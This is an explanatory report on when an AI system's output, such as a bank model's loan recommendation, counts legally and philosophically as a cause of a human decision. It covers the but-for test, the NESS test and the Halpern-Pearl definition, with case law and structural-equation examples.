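# When an AI system counts as a cause of a decision made by a person

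## What it means to ask whether an AI system caused a decision

Banks, landlords, employers and doctors now make many decisions with the help of AI systems. The system produces an output, such as a recommendation, score, ranking or warning, and a person with the authority to do so makes the decision. If the decision turns out badly or breaks the law, people will want to know whether the output caused it. Lawyers and philosophers have several tests for causation, which they developed mostly from cases of fires, gunshots and poisonings, and the tests do not always give the same result.

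The example throughout is a bank loan. Someone applies, and the bank's model processes the application file and recommends granting or refusing the loan (A). A loan officer, who may have their own view (H, for human), then makes the decision (D). The model's silence also counts as an output if it could have raised a warning. For example, if the model misses a forged payslip, the file looks clean to the officer.

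Two causal links in this example are easy to confuse. The first is from the output to the decision, where the recommendation brings about the refusal. The second is from the decision to the harm, where the refusal brings about the applicant's loss, such as the closure of a shop that needed the money. Either link can hold without the other. An officer may refuse only because the model recommended it, even though the shop would have closed anyway for lack of customers. Or the refusal may ruin the shop, even though the officer had settled on it before opening the model's report. The main subject here is the link from output to decision, which is harder to examine because it runs through a person's mind.

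In some processes, an AI system's output leads to harm with no human decision in between. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) compares hiring processes with different amounts of automation. In the most automated one, candidates below the AI ranking's threshold are rejected before any person sees them. People still use their judgement to choose among the remaining candidates, but the ranking has already narrowed the pool.

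### Why the answer matters

Tort law, under which injured people claim compensation, generally makes people pay for harm they caused, not for carelessness that caused no harm. A refused applicant who sues the company that sold the bank its model therefore has to show first that the model was a cause of the refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* sets out one justification for this rule, corrective justice, which holds that whoever culpably harms another must compensate them. Legal economists focus instead on incentives, and some would accept a looser notion of cause for that reason.

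This link matters even more in discrimination claims, because the refusal is itself the injury. The Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) concerned software that searches criminal records for landlords. The software is closer to a database filter than to a modern AI model, but the structure is the same. A property manager, WinnResidential, rejected Mikhail Arroyo's application after the software reported a record, which turned out to be a pending shoplifting charge. His mother sued the software company under the Fair Housing Act. The court agreed with her that a company can be liable without being the landlord, but she lost because the court concluded that the company had not caused the refusal in the sense the Act requires.

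A court has allowed job applicants to proceed with discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In June 2026 the court applied similar reasoning to a claim under California employment law. Lawyers at Duane Morris read that ruling as treating Workday as a company that allegedly took part in the decisions. Both rulings were on motions to dismiss, where a claim only has to be plausible, so neither required proof that the software caused any particular rejection.

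The degree of influence can also determine which duties apply to an AI system, since some statutes cover a system only if its output plays a large enough part in a decision. US lenders must already tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, which means making a causal claim about the decision. The advocacy group Better Markets, in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), faults the OCC, a federal bank regulator, for ignoring fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons. The wider rules on credit discrimination are also in dispute. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a suit against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for eliminating or narrowing three long-standing protections.

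### One refusal, and refusals in general

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes actual causation (also called "token" or "singular" causation), which relates particular events, as in "The drought caused the famine", from general causation, which concerns what a kind of thing tends to produce, as in "Drowsy driving causes crashes". Courts use the same distinction in cases about toxic chemicals. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for judges, explains that epidemiology addresses whether an agent can cause a disease, not whether it did so in a particular person. A claimant must show both that the exposure can cause the injury and that it caused this one (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, *Differential Etiology*).

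A claim that a recommendation caused one particular refusal is a claim of actual causation, and evidence about officers in general can only partly support it. In the loan example, suppose an experiment finds that officers refuse 30 out of 100 applicants when they see no recommendation, and 40 out of 100 similar applicants when the model recommends refusal. This would show that recommendations to refuse cause refusals in general, but an applicant among the 40 could not tell from these figures whether they would have been refused without the recommendation. The model's recommendations could also change the outcome of several cases without changing the average, if they lead some officers to refuse and others to grant the loan.

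### Cause, fault and liability

Calling an AI system's output a cause of a decision does not imply that anyone is to blame, since even a drought can be a cause. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018) describes a doctor whose treatment kills a patient with high blood pressure. The treatment caused the death, but blame may be inappropriate if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients. Halpern adds that a court may care more about what the doctor should have known. He also describes a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which. Only that marksman causes the prisoner's death, but on Halpern's measure each of the ten bears one tenth of the blame.

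Whether a software vendor was at fault is also separate from whether its model caused a decision. A vendor may test its model with great care, and the output may still cause a wrongful refusal. A reckless vendor's model may cause nothing because the officer never opened the report. Liability is a separate legal consequence, and what it requires besides causation varies from case to case. It usually requires fault, but not under rules of strict liability.

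People do not instinctively separate cause from blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on chains of events, including work by the psychologists Lagnado and Channon, whose participants rated intentional and foreseeable actions as both more causal and more blameworthy. So someone who feels that the loan officer, rather than the software, "really" caused a refusal may partly be judging who deserves the blame.

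### Factual cause and proximate cause

Courts in the English-speaking world usually split causation into two requirements. Factual cause (or "cause in fact") concerns whether the conduct made the result happen, and the standard test is whether the result would have happened but for the conduct. Proximate cause (or "legal cause") concerns whether the connection is close enough for the law to hold someone responsible. In *Burrage v. United States*, Justice Scalia (2014) wrote of "actual cause and legal cause", using "actual cause" to mean factual cause. Philosophers use "actual cause" to mean a cause of one particular event, and this report uses the term that way from here on.

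Courts require proximate cause as well as factual cause because too many things count as factual causes. Founding the bank, for example, is a factual cause of the refused loan, since the bank could not have refused it if nobody had founded the bank. But proximate cause has no precise definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on law lists the usual formulas (the cause must not be remote, the harm must not be unforeseeable, the route must not be freakish) and calls them bromides, which turn out not to be equivalent when judges apply them. Its example is an English case, *Regina v. Blaue*, in which a man stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing that she would die without it. The stabbing is plainly a factual cause of her death. Whether it is also the legal cause depends on proximate cause, and theorists disagree about whether that is a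 matter of fact or of policy.

In the loan example, a person's choice always comes between the output and the harm, and the rules on when such a choice relieves an earlier party of responsibility are part of proximate cause. Proximate cause decided the CoreLogic case. The Second Circuit wrote that WinnResidential rejected Arroyo "because of" the software's report, which sounds like a finding of factual cause. It still held that the software company did not cause the denial, because the Fair Housing Act requires a direct relation between conduct and injury, and foreseeability alone does not establish one. A headline reading "court finds software did not cause refusal" would be accurate but would mislead most readers about what the court had found. The Justice Department had filed a brief urging a standard causation analysis in place of the trial court's focus on who controlled the final decision.

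### The example as a set of equations

A structural model consists of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on others. Let A be 1 if the bank's AI system recommends refusing the loan and 0 if it recommends granting it. Let H be 1 if the officer's own view is to refuse and 0 if it is to grant. Let D be 1 if the officer refuses the loan and 0 otherwise.

If either input is enough for a refusal, then D = max(A, H), which is 1 whenever A or H is 1. If a refusal takes both, then D = min(A, H). Halpern introduces the same two equations with the example of a forest fire. In dry woods, either lightning or a dropped match will start a fire, and in wet woods it takes both. The equals sign works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program, so changing A can change D, but changing D does not change A.

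An intervention sets a variable by replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas and the igniter. Someone could instead set the flame by pouring in kerosene and lighting it. The flame would still affect how the meat cooks, but the position of the gas knob wouldn't change.

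In the loan example, setting A to 0 means changing the recommendation on the officer's screen while keeping the applicant's income and debts and the officer's habits the same. It does not mean imagining a richer applicant whom the model would have passed. (Whether to swap in the opposite recommendation or none at all is a separate, large problem.) The distinction matters because the officer reads the same file that the model processes. If A and H both follow from the file, and D = H, the officer and the model may agree on nearly every application even though switching A would never change a decision.

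Three cases cause most of the trouble for the tests of causation, and each has a simple equation.

The first case is rubber-stamping, where an officer approves whatever the model recommends without forming a view. Let S be 1 if the officer signs off and 0 otherwise. A refusal requires both a recommendation to refuse and a signature, so D = min(A, S). D = 0 covers both granted loans and applications that are still pending. Because this officer signs everything, S is always 1 and the equation reduces to D = A, which does not include H.

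In a full override, the officer's view (H) differs from the recommendation (A) and determines the decision (D), so D = H. The recommendation does not appear in this equation because modellers leave out any variable that makes no difference. But H may have its own equation, which may include A. For example, an officer might grant a loan because the model's recommendation to refuse it looked odd and led the officer to reread the file.

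The remaining case is redundancy, where D = max(A1, A2). Here A1 is the model's recommendation and A2 is another input that would be enough by itself for a refusal, such as a second model's score or the officer's own view.

The events of a single day rarely reveal which equation is the right one. Suppose the model recommended refusal, the officer independently favoured refusal, and the officer refused, so that A, H and D all equal 1. At least four equations fit:

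| Equation | How the officer decides | D after switching A to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D = A | follows the model | 0 |
| D = H | follows their own view | 1 |
| D = max(A, H) | refuses if either favours refusal | 1 |
| D = min(A, H) | refuses only if both do | 0 |

Two people who accept the same definition of cause can therefore still disagree about whether the recommendation caused this refusal, because they disagree about how the officer makes decisions. Halpern considers this an advantage of the method. He holds that one thing causes another only relative to a model, that there may be no single right model, and that the useful argument is about which model fits the world better. The choice of variables also matters, because someone who leaves smoking out of a model of lung cancer cannot use that model to conclude that smoking caused the cancer.

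Even the right equation may not settle whether the AI system caused the decision in cases of redundancy. In overdetermination, two or more conditions are each enough for the event and all of them operate, as when both scores favour refusal and the officer acts on both. In preemption, one sufficient condition produces the event and stops another from operating. Suppose the bank sends an application to a senior underwriter only when the model does not recommend refusal, and this underwriter would have refused this applicant. Let R be 1 if the underwriter refuses, and let D now stand for a refusal by either person. Then R = 1 − A and D = max(A, R). In the actual case A is 1, so R is 0 and the bank refuses. If A were 0, R would be 1 and the bank would still refuse.

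In both situations, changing only the model's recommendation does not change the refusal, but few people would conclude that the recommendation had nothing to do with it. The equations show what depends on what, but identifying the causes requires a further rule. The first rule courts turn to is the but-for test.

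## The but-for test and what to compare with

Under the but-for test, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Robertson (2009) calls it the dominant test of factual cause in American courts. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopts it in section 26 of its summary of American injury law, the Restatement (Third) of Torts (quoted in Open Casebook).

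Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, defines the but-for test exactly for structural models and calls it counterfactual dependence. E = e depends on C = c if both actually hold and setting C to some other value c′ would make E differ from e. By this definition, a recommendation to refuse is a but-for cause of the refusal if the officer always follows the model (D = A). It is not a but-for cause if either the recommendation or the officer's own view is enough for a refusal (D = max(A, H)) and the officer also favoured refusal.

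The test is attractive because responsibility seems to depend on making a difference. People blame a successful poisoner more than a failed one, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the thought, if results matter in this way then it should also matter whether the result would have happened anyway. Robertson quotes an old truism of tort law, that nobody should pay for a loss to which their wrong did not contribute. (Contributing to a loss may not be the same as being necessary for it, which is where the trouble with the test begins.)

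The English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968) is a standard illustration of the but-for test. On the morning of 1 January 1966, three night-watchmen came to the hospital's emergency department and told a nurse that they had been vomiting since drinking tea at about 5 am. The doctor on duty did not examine them, and advised them by telephone to go home and call their own doctors. One of them, Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later. The judge found that the hospital had fallen below the standard of care, but Barnett's widow lost because there was little or no chance that the hospital would have given him the antidote in time, even if it had admitted him.

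The same reasoning applies to an AI system that should have raised a warning and didn't. Suppose the bank's model misses a forged payslip and the officer grants the loan. If the officer always dismisses warnings about payslips, the missing warning made no difference to the decision, however bad the model's error was.

### What to put in place of the output

In *Barnett* the judge compared the doctor's conduct with proper treatment rather than simply deleting it. The but-for test always requires replacing the conduct with something, but its formula does not specify what. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a sailor drowns after someone carelessly destroys a life preserver. Without that act, the life preserver might have been on deck, or heavy seas might have destroyed it instead. The legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016) raise the same problem about a driver going ten miles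 an hour over the limit. If he had not been speeding, he might have been driving at the limit, or he might have been playing golf.

Whether AI advice passes the but-for test can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose the bank's model recommends refusal whenever an applicant's debt payments exceed 40% of income, and the officer always follows its recommendation. This applicant's payments are 45%, but a fault in the model adds a stranger's car loan to the file, so it calculates 60% and recommends refusal. A sound model would have calculated 45% and also recommended refusal, so the officer would still have refused the loan. With no recommendation, the officer would have noticed that the applicant's shop had just won a large contract, and would have granted the loan.

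Without the system, the refusal would not have happened, so the output is a but-for cause of it. A sound system would still have led to a refusal, so the fault in the output is not a but-for cause. In the structural model, the two comparisons are interventions on different variables. Let F be 1 if the fault is present and 0 if someone has repaired it. The system recommends refusal if 45 + 15F is greater than 40, which is true for either value of F, so the decision depends on A but not on F.

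Beckers's definition still leaves us to choose what to compare with, because it requires only that *some* other value of C would have changed the result. If A can take the value "no recommendation", that value is enough to make the output a cause, whatever a sound model would have recommended.

Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that courts implicitly compare the defendant's conduct with lawful conduct. He suggests replacing the but-for formula with "if the defendant had acted lawfully, the plaintiff would have met a better fate". The right comparison then depends on what the defendant did wrong. If the complaint is that the vendor supplied a faulty model, the right comparison is with a sound model, and the applicant loses on the but-for test.

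Often there is more than one way to act lawfully, though. The applicant might point out that the vendor could also have complied by withdrawing the faulty model. Without a recommendation, the officer would have granted the loan. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, answers this argument using an English shipping case, *The Empire Jamaica*. A ship's owners had hired an unlicensed pilot, who fell asleep on duty, and the ship crashed. The court held that the missing licence did not cause the crash, since the pilot was generally competent and there was no reason to think a licence would have kept him awake. The owners could also have obeyed the law by keeping the ship in port, which would have prevented the crash. Broadbent's rule is that the comparison may include only the bare performance of the duty, and not a particular way of performing it that happens to help the claimant.

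Under this rule, the applicant cannot insist on withdrawal as the comparison, because repair would have been just as lawful. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, reaches a similar result more directly, by comparing against the smallest change that would have made the conduct non-negligent. But if nobody could have repaired the model, withdrawal would have been the only lawful course, and the faulty output would be a but-for cause of the refusal.

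Two more contrasts are realistic for a bank. Before it bought the model, it may have used an older scorecard that counted missed payments and ignored debts. This applicant has never missed a payment, so the scorecard would have recommended granting the loan. Or the bank might have employed a human adviser, who would have worked out the 45% figure and advised refusal. Assume that the officer would have followed either. If Schaffer is right that the contrast is lawful conduct, each comparison suits a different complaint:

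| Contrast | Decision | But-for cause? | Complaint it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No system | Grant | Yes | The bank had no right to use an AI system for this decision |
| Sound model | Refuse | No | The vendor supplied a faulty model |
| Older scorecard | Grant | Yes | The bank had to keep the scorecard until it had approval for the new model, and did not |
| Human adviser | Refuse | No | The applicant was entitled to have a person assess the file |

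The first row is also the natural comparison for someone who wants to know only whether the advice influenced the officer, not whether anyone did wrong.

Broadbent concludes that which contrast applies is a question of law, while whether the wrongful act makes a difference relative to that contrast is a question of fact. So an expert may testify that the officer would have granted the loan without a recommendation, but this testimony cannot establish that "without a recommendation" is the right comparison.

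A fault may also contribute to a refusal without leaving the applicant worse off. Stapleton (2013), in *Unnecessary Causes*, proposes that courts separate whether a breach of duty contributed to an injury from whether the injury leaves the victim worse off than if nobody had wronged them. She has in mind contributions to a mechanism that is "over-subscribed", meaning that it had more than it needed. The stranger's car loan fits this description rather well. It was part of the 60% total that exceeded the model's limit, so it arguably contributed to the refusal, but the applicant's own debts were already enough. Stapleton's approach would allow a court to find that the loan contributed to the refusal and that the applicant was no worse off because of it, whereas the but-for test gives a single "no" for both questions.

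### Whether courts look at the fault or at the whole output

The vendor's defence in the example works only if the court requires the harm to depend on the vendor's fault, and scholars disagree about how regularly courts require this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts deny liability for lack of such dependence only "occasionally and inconsistently". Wright thinks courts clearly require the claimant to connect the harm with the wrongful aspect of the conduct, such as the excess speed rather than the driving. He blames the American Law Institute for obscuring this. Its first Restatement made people who carry on very dangerous activities liable for harm from whatever makes the activity so dangerous. The second made them liable for harm resulting from the activity as a whole, though only harm of the kind that made it so dangerous.

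*The Empire Jamaica* is clearly an example of the stricter approach, because the court examined the missing licence and not the voyage. On the other side, Wright acknowledges a couple of American cases about missing product warnings in which, on another scholar's reading, the courts looked at the defendant's overall conduct, but he calls them idiosyncratic. His position probably describes ordinary negligence cases better than the encyclopedia's does, although neither source includes a count of cases.

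Wright and Puppe, citing Steel, report that Germany has an intermediate rule. Once the claimant proves that the defendant's conduct as a whole caused the injury, the defendant has to prove that the wrongful aspect did not. For AI advice, this would shift much of the burden of proof to the vendor. The applicant would need to show only that the officer acted on the recommendation. The vendor, which has the model and can rerun it with the fault repaired, would then have to show that the recommendation would have been the same.

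### Two fires

In the loan example, the but-for test gives a different answer for each contrast, but at least one of the answers is "yes". In other cases, the test identifies no cause. For example, two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. Let F1 and F2 each be 1 if that fire is burning and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if the house burns, so that B = max(F1, F2). Setting either F1 or F2 alone to 0 leaves B at 1, so neither fire is a but-for cause.

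Under the but-for test, if two careless people each lit one of the fires, both would escape liability because each could point to the other's fire. Judges have found this absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts universally impose liability when each of two culpable people did enough to produce the harm, and almost always do so when the other sufficient cause was natural. The leading American case is *Anderson*, about merged fires. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022), it has stood for generations for the rule that someone can be liable for one of several sufficient causes. Sebok (2024) reads section 27 of the third Restatement as firmly supporting *Anderson*. In Australia, the High Court declined in *March v Stramare* (1991) to treat the but-for test as the only test of causation. One of Justice Deane's reasons was that the test could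 treat an injury with two independent causes as having none.

A few people accept the test's answer. Wright and Puppe describe the German scholar Friedrich Toepel as almost alone in insisting that neither fire is individually a cause. The philosopher David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, set such cases aside as useless for testing theories because he thought people have no firm opinions about them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the court decisions.

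Suppose instead that the first fire destroys the house an hour before the second arrives. Under the but-for test, neither fire is a cause here either, because the house would have burned down anyway, but almost everyone would say that only the first fire was a cause. A good revision of the test therefore has to count both fires when they merge, but only the first when the second arrives after the house is gone.

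### Repairing the test

One way to fix the test is to describe the event in more detail, as the commentary to the Model Penal Code, a model for American criminal statutes, does. A court then considers whether, without the first fire, the house would have burned down when, where and exactly as it did, rather than whether it would have burned down at all. Two merged fires probably leave a different pattern of debris from one, so each is necessary for the particular destruction that occurred. Specifying the time helps when the second fire arrives late, because without the first fire the house would have stood for another hour.

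It is hard to know which details to add. Wright notes that if "death by two bullets" is an acceptable description of a death, then so is "death while wearing pink suspenders", and the suspenders become a cause. Anyone who includes the bullets but leaves out the suspenders has already decided which of them mattered. The added details are also usually irrelevant to the legal injury, which in a homicide is the death, whatever time it happened. Similarly, the refused applicant is complaining about the refusal, not the wording of the letter.

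Sometimes describing an outcome in more detail does not help identify its cause. Broadbent describes a man who presses the button that arms his alarm clock, not knowing that his wife has already pressed it. His press does not cause the alarm to ring. But the alarm rings at the same time and just as loudly as it would have if only he had pressed the button, so even the most detailed description of the ringing would not show whose press caused it. Many bank decisions are more like the alarm than the fire, because a standard refusal letter is the same whichever input led to it.

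Another repair treats the causes as a group. If neither fire had occurred, the house would have survived, so the two fires together are a but-for cause. Under one version, which German lawyers call the "formula of alternatives", each of several conditions is a cause if removing any one of them would not change the result but removing all of them would. This correctly makes each of the merged fires a cause, but it wrongly includes the late fire too, because removing both fires would have saved the house whenever the second one arrived. It can also include irrelevant conditions. If a neighbour's radio is added to the two fires, removing any one of the three would not change the result but removing all three would, so the radio counts as a cause of the house burning down.

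Section 27 of the third Restatement contains a variant in which the court ignores the competing cause. Each act counts if, without the others, it would have been a but-for cause of the harm "at the same time". Those words seem to exclude a fire that arrives an hour late, though they would not exclude a competing cause that never took effect but would have produced the harm at the same moment. Wright and Puppe consider this variant equivalent in practice to grouping, and find it odd that the Institute adopted it when its own comments on section 27 set out a better test.

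The most careful repair is the "targeted but-for test", which Stapleton proposed in 2001. A court may remove other factors, in any order, as long as the outcome might still have happened without them. If, at any stage, removing the targeted factor as well would prevent the outcome, that factor played a role. In the case of the merged fires, the house still burns if the court removes the second fire, but not if it then removes the first as well. The first fire therefore played a role, and removing the fires in the reverse order shows that the second did too. The radio played no role, since removing it never changes the outcome.

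Wright objects that the test cannot be used to identify preemption. For example, Bob puts a deadly poison in Mary's tea, which she is certain to drink within minutes, but Dave shoots her dead before she does. Without the shot, Mary would still have died from the poison, but without either she would have lived. Under the test, the poison therefore counts as a cause of her death, although she never drank it. Specifying the time of death does not help if the poison would have killed her at the same instant as the bullet.

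To prevent this, Stapleton had added that the claimant may not remove a factor that completely preempted the one at issue. Wright replies that this restriction is circular, because a court must know that the shot preempted the poison before it can apply the test. He seems to be right, although the circularity does little harm where other evidence shows what happened, as an autopsy would in Mary's case. It is a more serious defect for decisions, where it is often unclear which of two inputs the officer acted on.

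Wright's objection about unequal fires is weaker. Suppose two fires merge and destroy a house, and only the larger would have destroyed it alone. The test doesn't count the smaller fire as a cause, whatever order the fires are removed in, but Wright thinks it plainly contributed. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts are inconsistent about liability for the smaller cause in such cases, so the test may be no worse here than the law.

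Wright and Stapleton also disagree about a traveller in the desert. One enemy poisons the traveller's keg of water, a second enemy, unaware of the poison, empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst. Wright holds that only the emptying caused the death. Stapleton regards the dispute as one about responsibility, and asks what would follow if the poison had smelled so strong that the traveller would never have drunk the water. In that case, the first enemy would also have deprived the traveller of water. Wright answers that the traveller neither smelled the poison nor chose to go thirsty, so that sequence of events was never completed.

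Stapleton later proposed another version in *An Extended But-For Test for the Causal Relation* (2015), as a simpler alternative to theories based on sufficient sets of conditions. Wright and Puppe object that it handles preemption by going back to fine descriptions of the result, such as death "by thirst". Under Wright's own solution, the NESS test, a cause must be necessary for the sufficiency of some set of conditions that actually produced the result, but it need not be necessary for the result itself.

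## The NESS test and its formal versions

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1843 that an effect follows from a whole set of conditions and not from any one of them. A struck match lights only if it is dry and has oxygen around it. Mill saw no scientific basis for singling out the striking as "the cause", though people may do so because it interests them most.

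Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace the NESS test back to Mill. In 1959 the legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré applied Mill's idea to particular events. On their account, a condition is causally relevant if it completes a set of conditions jointly sufficient for the result. They were mainly interested in how people pick one relevant condition as *the* cause, and lawyers took little notice of the test. Puppe worked out a version in German in 1980 without knowing of theirs. Wright revived theirs in 1985 and named it the NESS test.

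In 1965 the philosopher John Mackie published an idea similar to the NESS test. He called a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. One of his examples was a short circuit that starts a house fire. The short circuit is not enough by itself, because there must also be something flammable nearby. The full set of conditions is enough, but the others would not be enough without the short circuit. A different set, such as one that includes a dropped cigarette, could also have started a fire. Mackie used this idea only to describe causal laws. He still judged particular events by the but-for test, so he did not count either of two merged fires as a cause by itself.

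As Wright states the NESS test, a condition contributed to a result if and only if it belonged to a set of conditions that all actually held and that were together sufficient for the result, but would not have been sufficient without it.

To apply this to the first of the two merged fires, we list conditions that actually held: the first fire, oxygen, fuel along the fire's path, no heavy rain, and a house still standing when the fire arrived. Together these were enough to burn the house down. Without the first fire, the remaining conditions on the list are not enough, so the first fire was a cause. A matching list with the second fire in place of the first shows that the second was a cause too. In each case we leave the other fire off the list, after checking that it did not prevent anything on the list from happening, but we don't have to imagine that it never existed.

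If the second fire arrives an hour late, its list fails because no house is standing by then, so only the first fire is a cause. The neighbour's radio is never a cause, because any list that is sufficient with the radio is also sufficient without it. The test therefore gives the answers that the but-for test and most of its repairs could not. Wright and Puppe report that few courts have heard of the test, but that those that have understood it have generally accepted or relied on it.

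The test also covers contributions too small to produce the outcome alone, even with all the background conditions in place. In the New York case *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), twenty-six mills each discharged a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made a landowner's property useless. If it took twenty discharges to do this, each mill's discharge is a necessary element of a sufficient set that contains nineteen others.

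Wright extends this to amounts from a single source, but Puppe does not. Their disagreement matters for the faulty model in the loan example, where the applicant's own debts (45% of income) exceeded the 40% limit even without the stranger's car loan (15%). Wright's approach lets us truthfully describe the applicant's debts as "at least 30%". This description guarantees that the limit is exceeded only if the stranger's loan is added, so on his approach the fault was a cause of the recommendation, although a sound model would have made the same one. Puppe would say the fault was not a cause, since the applicant's debts were sufficient by themselves and the stranger's loan was not.

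Wright replies that it cannot matter which source supplied which amount, and the example supports him. Suppose the applicant's 45% consists of a mortgage (30%) and a van loan (15%). Neither exceeds the limit alone, but the mortgage and the stranger's loan together form a sufficient set, so Puppe's rule also seems to make the fault a cause. The answer should not depend on whether we count the applicant's debts as one condition or two. Wright's answer does not mean that the vendor must pay, because he treats the fact that the applicant would have been no better off without the fault as a separate limit on liability.

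### What "sufficient" has to mean

Halpern objects that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient". He uses a variant of Wright's poisoned tea example in which the victim, Pamela, drinks the tea, but a gunman kills her before the poison takes effect. Two conditions that held, that someone poisoned the tea and that Pamela drank it, together seem to guarantee her death, and drinking the tea would not guarantee it without the poison. The test therefore seems to count the poisoning as a cause of her death, even though it played no part in it.

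Wright answers that the set is incomplete because it also needs Pamela to be alive when the poison takes effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that the set is just as sufficient without this condition, since Pamela ends up dead whether the poison kills her or she is already dead when it takes effect.

Wright defends the test by distinguishing two kinds of sufficiency. Conditions are lawfully sufficient for a result if they guarantee it, given the laws of nature. They are causally sufficient if they make up the complete "if" part of a causal law, they all actually held, and the result is what the law's "then" part describes. A causal law also runs in only one direction. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, illustrate the difference with a flagpole. Its height follows from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not cause the height. Similarly,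 the poisoning and the drinking were lawfully sufficient for Pamela's death but not causally sufficient, because the law describing how this poison kills applies only to someone who is still alive when the poison acts.

This deals with the shooting, but Halpern also objects that if the set must include Pamela's being alive, it should presumably include her not being immune to the poison and nobody's having given her an antidote. He sees no principle that determines where the list ends. Wright refers to the conditions in the "relevant causal law", but Halpern finds no definition of either "causal law" or "relevant".

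Fumerton and Kress raise a similar objection with a case about a ship. A collapsed bridge blocks the ship's way up a river, and a second bridge further up has collapsed too. Wright holds that only the first collapse delayed the ship, which never reached the second bridge. But the second collapse, together with the ship's position and the lack of another route, also guarantees that the ship will not arrive. To exclude the second collapse, Wright has to rely on causal sufficiency, and his test is then "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation". Wright rejects the charge of circularity. The charge seems strong against NESS as a philosophical analysis, but a court can often use the test despite it. A pathologist, for example, knows how a poison works and which conditions it needs, and the test then shows how to use that knowledge.

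### The test in equations

Beckers avoids the problem of undefined laws by using the equations of a structural model as the causal laws. Like Wright's laws, these equations run in only one direction. A set of values is sufficient for a result if the equation for the result produces it whatever values the other variables take. A value *directly* NESS-causes a result if it is sufficient together with some other actual values, and those other values are not sufficient without it. A value is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes connects it to the result.

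Suppose the model recommends refusing the loan and the officer also favours refusal. If either is sufficient alone for a refusal (D = max(A, H)), both the recommendation and the officer's view are NESS causes. If a refusal requires both (D = min(A, H)), neither is sufficient alone, but together they are, so both are again causes. If the officer ignores the model (D = H), the recommendation is not a cause.

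Chains of direct NESS causes create a problem in the example of the senior underwriter, who sees an application only when the model does not recommend refusal, and who would have refused this applicant (R = 1 − A and D = max(A, R)). If the model recommends refusal, its recommendation is a direct NESS cause of the refusal, as it should be. If the model recommends granting the loan, that recommendation sends the file to the underwriter, who refuses. Each step is a direct NESS cause of the next, so the recommendation to *grant* the loan is a NESS cause of the refusal. This is hard to accept, since the bank would have refused the loan whichever recommendation the model made.

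Beckers removes such results by also requiring a cause to make a difference. In earlier work with Joost Vennekens, he required that some alternative to the cause would not have been a NESS cause of the same result. This is too strict in the underwriter example, because either recommendation leads to a refusal through some chain, so neither would ever count as a cause.

His Counterfactual NESS definition compares the chains instead. A value causes a result if it leads to that result by some chain, and some alternative value would not lead to it by the same chain or by one that uses only variables from that chain. A recommendation to refuse leads directly to the refusal, while a recommendation to grant would lead to it only through the underwriter, so the recommendation to refuse is a cause. A recommendation to grant leads to the refusal through the underwriter, while a recommendation to refuse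 would lead to it directly, without any new variable, so the recommendation to grant is not a cause. To be a cause, the output must therefore affect how the decision came about, but it need not change the decision itself.

The definition's result depends on how finely the causal model describes the process. Suppose we describe the same bank but add a variable M for a refusal that the officer issues on the AI model's recommendation, so that M = A and D = max(M, R). A recommendation to refuse now has its own intermediate step, which is not on the underwriter's chain, so the recommendation to grant becomes a cause of the refusal again.

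### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl start from the but-for test rather than from sufficient sets. On their definition, the result need not depend on the cause as things actually stood, but it must do so when we hold certain other variables at chosen values. The 2005 version has three clauses:

1. The cause and the result both actually happened.
2. We can hold some other variables at chosen values so that changing the cause changes the result. If we leave the cause as it was, the result must still happen, even when we hold only some of those variables at the chosen values, and even when we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
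3. The cause includes nothing superfluous. (Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of a forest fire if dropping the match is enough.)

The long second clause handles preemption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we hold Billy's throw at "no". The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws and stays whole if she doesn't.

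We can try the same for Billy by holding Suzy's throw at "no". The bottle then shatters if Billy throws and stays whole if he doesn't, which satisfies the first half of the clause. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we return the "Billy's rock hits" variable to its actual value, "no", the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws and Suzy doesn't. This violates the second half of the clause, so Billy's throw was not a cause.

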